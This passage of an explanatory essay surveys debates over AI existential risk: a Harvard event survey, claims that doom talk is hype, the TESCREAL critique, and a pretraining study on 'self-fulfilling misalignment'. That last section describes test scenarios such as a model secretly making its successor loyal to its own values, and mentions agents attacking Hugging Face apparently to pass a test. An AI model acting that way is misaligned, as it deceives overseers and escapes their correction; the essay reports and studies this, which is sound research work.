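On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering arguments and objections from Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department. The audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

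About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose only from about 51% to 57%, and 61% gave the same answer as before. Newcomers' answers changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

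The attendees had chosen to come, so they were probably more open to the idea than most people. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They also had to answer on the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference. The study shows that an hour's discussion can change some interested newcomers' estimates, at least briefly, but not that the new estimates are more accurate.

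Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that fear of extinction has not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They think warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health work better, and tested their messages on 1,063 people. The four work for advocacy, policy and communications organisations, which need messages that get results. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms, though any resulting laws might do little about superintelligence.

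### Whether doom is good advertising

A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. *Nature*'s editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which tends to fade when a product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date. Nobody can check such a promise now, so investors keep paying. Talk of existential risk helps sustain deep hype, because an investor who claims to be protecting humanity can present a huge gamble as a moral duty. This account fits some company speeches well, but not *AI 2027*, which gives dates for its forecasts.

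The companies have also done things that cost them money. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warnings without taking either step.

Giving up sales doesn't by itself prove sincerity, though. Suppose, using invented figures, that withholding a model loses a company $1 billion in sales. If investors value the company at $1 trillion, the publicity only has to raise that value by 0.1% to offset the loss. OpenAI's customers also didn't wait long, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On the other hand, news that a company can't control its product may frighten customers away. The British government's tests of GPT-6 Astra are better evidence of danger than a chief executive's statements, because the testers had nothing to sell.

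Critics also disagree about what the companies gain. *Nature*'s editors thought fear would weaken the case for regulation, while Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would hurt smaller rivals. Different companies might use different strategies. But a critic who treats both supporting and opposing a law as proof of self-interest needs to say what an honest company would do differently.

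Executives may have found the fear of advanced AI useful, but commercial motives can't explain where it came from. Wiener warned about machines with badly stated purposes in 1960, when there were no AI companies to promote, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the product altogether.

### Religious and ideological patterns

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, finds that popular books about robots and AI share the main features of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Those believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a new and heavenly one, and expected to receive purified bodies to live in there. In the AI version, people are frustrated by the limits of their bodies and hope to live on as software in a paradise that machines create. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) sees the same hopes in current promises that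 technology will mend a broken world and free the mind from the body.

The pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil very well. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because the superintelligence they foresee kills everyone, including the people who warned about it, and no one reaches paradise. They do think superintelligence could bring a wonderful future, but only if people first solve the technical problem of aligning it.

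Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make a more political argument. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion, and cosmists want to settle and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

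In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and traces it to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change the population by influencing who had children. Torres says some also developed the idea of going beyond humanity, and that genetic engineering and AI later offered new ways to do it. Torres sees doomers and accelerationists as two schools in one movement, wanting much the same digital future in space and differing mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone first.

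*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarises a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres. They conclude that the old eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of safety helps the builders avoid responsibility.

The history supports part of this, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk came out of the transhumanist circle of the 1990s. A reader who doesn't know about that origin might think the definition is neutral.

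Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as the beliefs that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise find Republicans and Democrats very similar, because both believe in elections. But many people hold one of the seven TESCREAL views without the others. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wishing to become posthuman. Brennan also denies that hoping for a better world makes a movement a religion, and thinks the main dispute is factual, since whether someone gives AI priority over climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten humanity within thirty years.

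This last reply goes a little too far, because values also affect how much risk people will accept. But Torres's own position supports Brennan on one point, because Torres rejects the whole bundle and still favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what MIRI wants.

#### Why a belief's origin doesn't settle its truth

Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of regression, which Hoes and Gilardi used to analyse their experiments. Nobody thinks Galton's connection to eugenics makes their results wrong. People check whether a regression is sound by looking at the data and the calculation. Likewise, they have to examine the systems and the arguments to find out whether AI might escape control.

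How people came to hold a belief affects how much we should trust their agreement about it. If a hundred researchers came to fear AI by reading the same book, their agreement adds little to the book's argument. Agreement among a hundred employees whose salaries depend on AI being safe likewise adds little evidence that it is safe.

A belief's origins matter more when it is about which futures are good, because no experiment can correct it. If a small group of transhumanists decided what counts as fulfilling humanity's potential, that is a good reason to ask other people, though it doesn't prove that the group was wrong.

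### Whether stories about bad AI make AI worse

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about deceptive AI. A model playing an AI assistant might therefore imitate the AIs described in that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" and test it by training models from scratch.

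The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI or evil non-human characters removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly for one version and behaving well for the other.

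Tice and colleagues then asked the models to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of imagined situations. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model had to decide whether to secretly make its successor loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered the situations drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

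| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, and they also helped on the textbook questions, where bad examples made no difference. The benefit lasted after further training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When Tice and colleagues then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model with extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the conduct that the later training discouraged. But adding the bad examples only late in the process caused a lasting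 increase in misaligned choices.

These models were far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, and Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat each training run to measure how much results varied by chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies use, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Above all, the models were tested on choosing between two answers, which is different from behaving well over a long task. A model can learn what a good AI would say without sharing its values, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's cube-making machine could pass an ethics exam.

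The study is also weak evidence about the effect of any one warning, because the added stories came to about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 37,500 books of 100,000 words each. The version with text removed can't isolate the effect of doomsday writing, because it also lost ordinary discussion of AI. Nobody has shown that such stories contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, and a simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to pass a test.

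If the effect does occur in stronger models, some fears would be partly self-fulfilling, but an AI that learned harmful behaviour from fiction would be just as dangerous as one that developed it another way. The results also don't support avoiding the subject, because many of the helpful documents openly discussed the danger, describing an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it. A developer worried about what a model is trained on can add more documents like these, though in this study doing so lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four percentage points.
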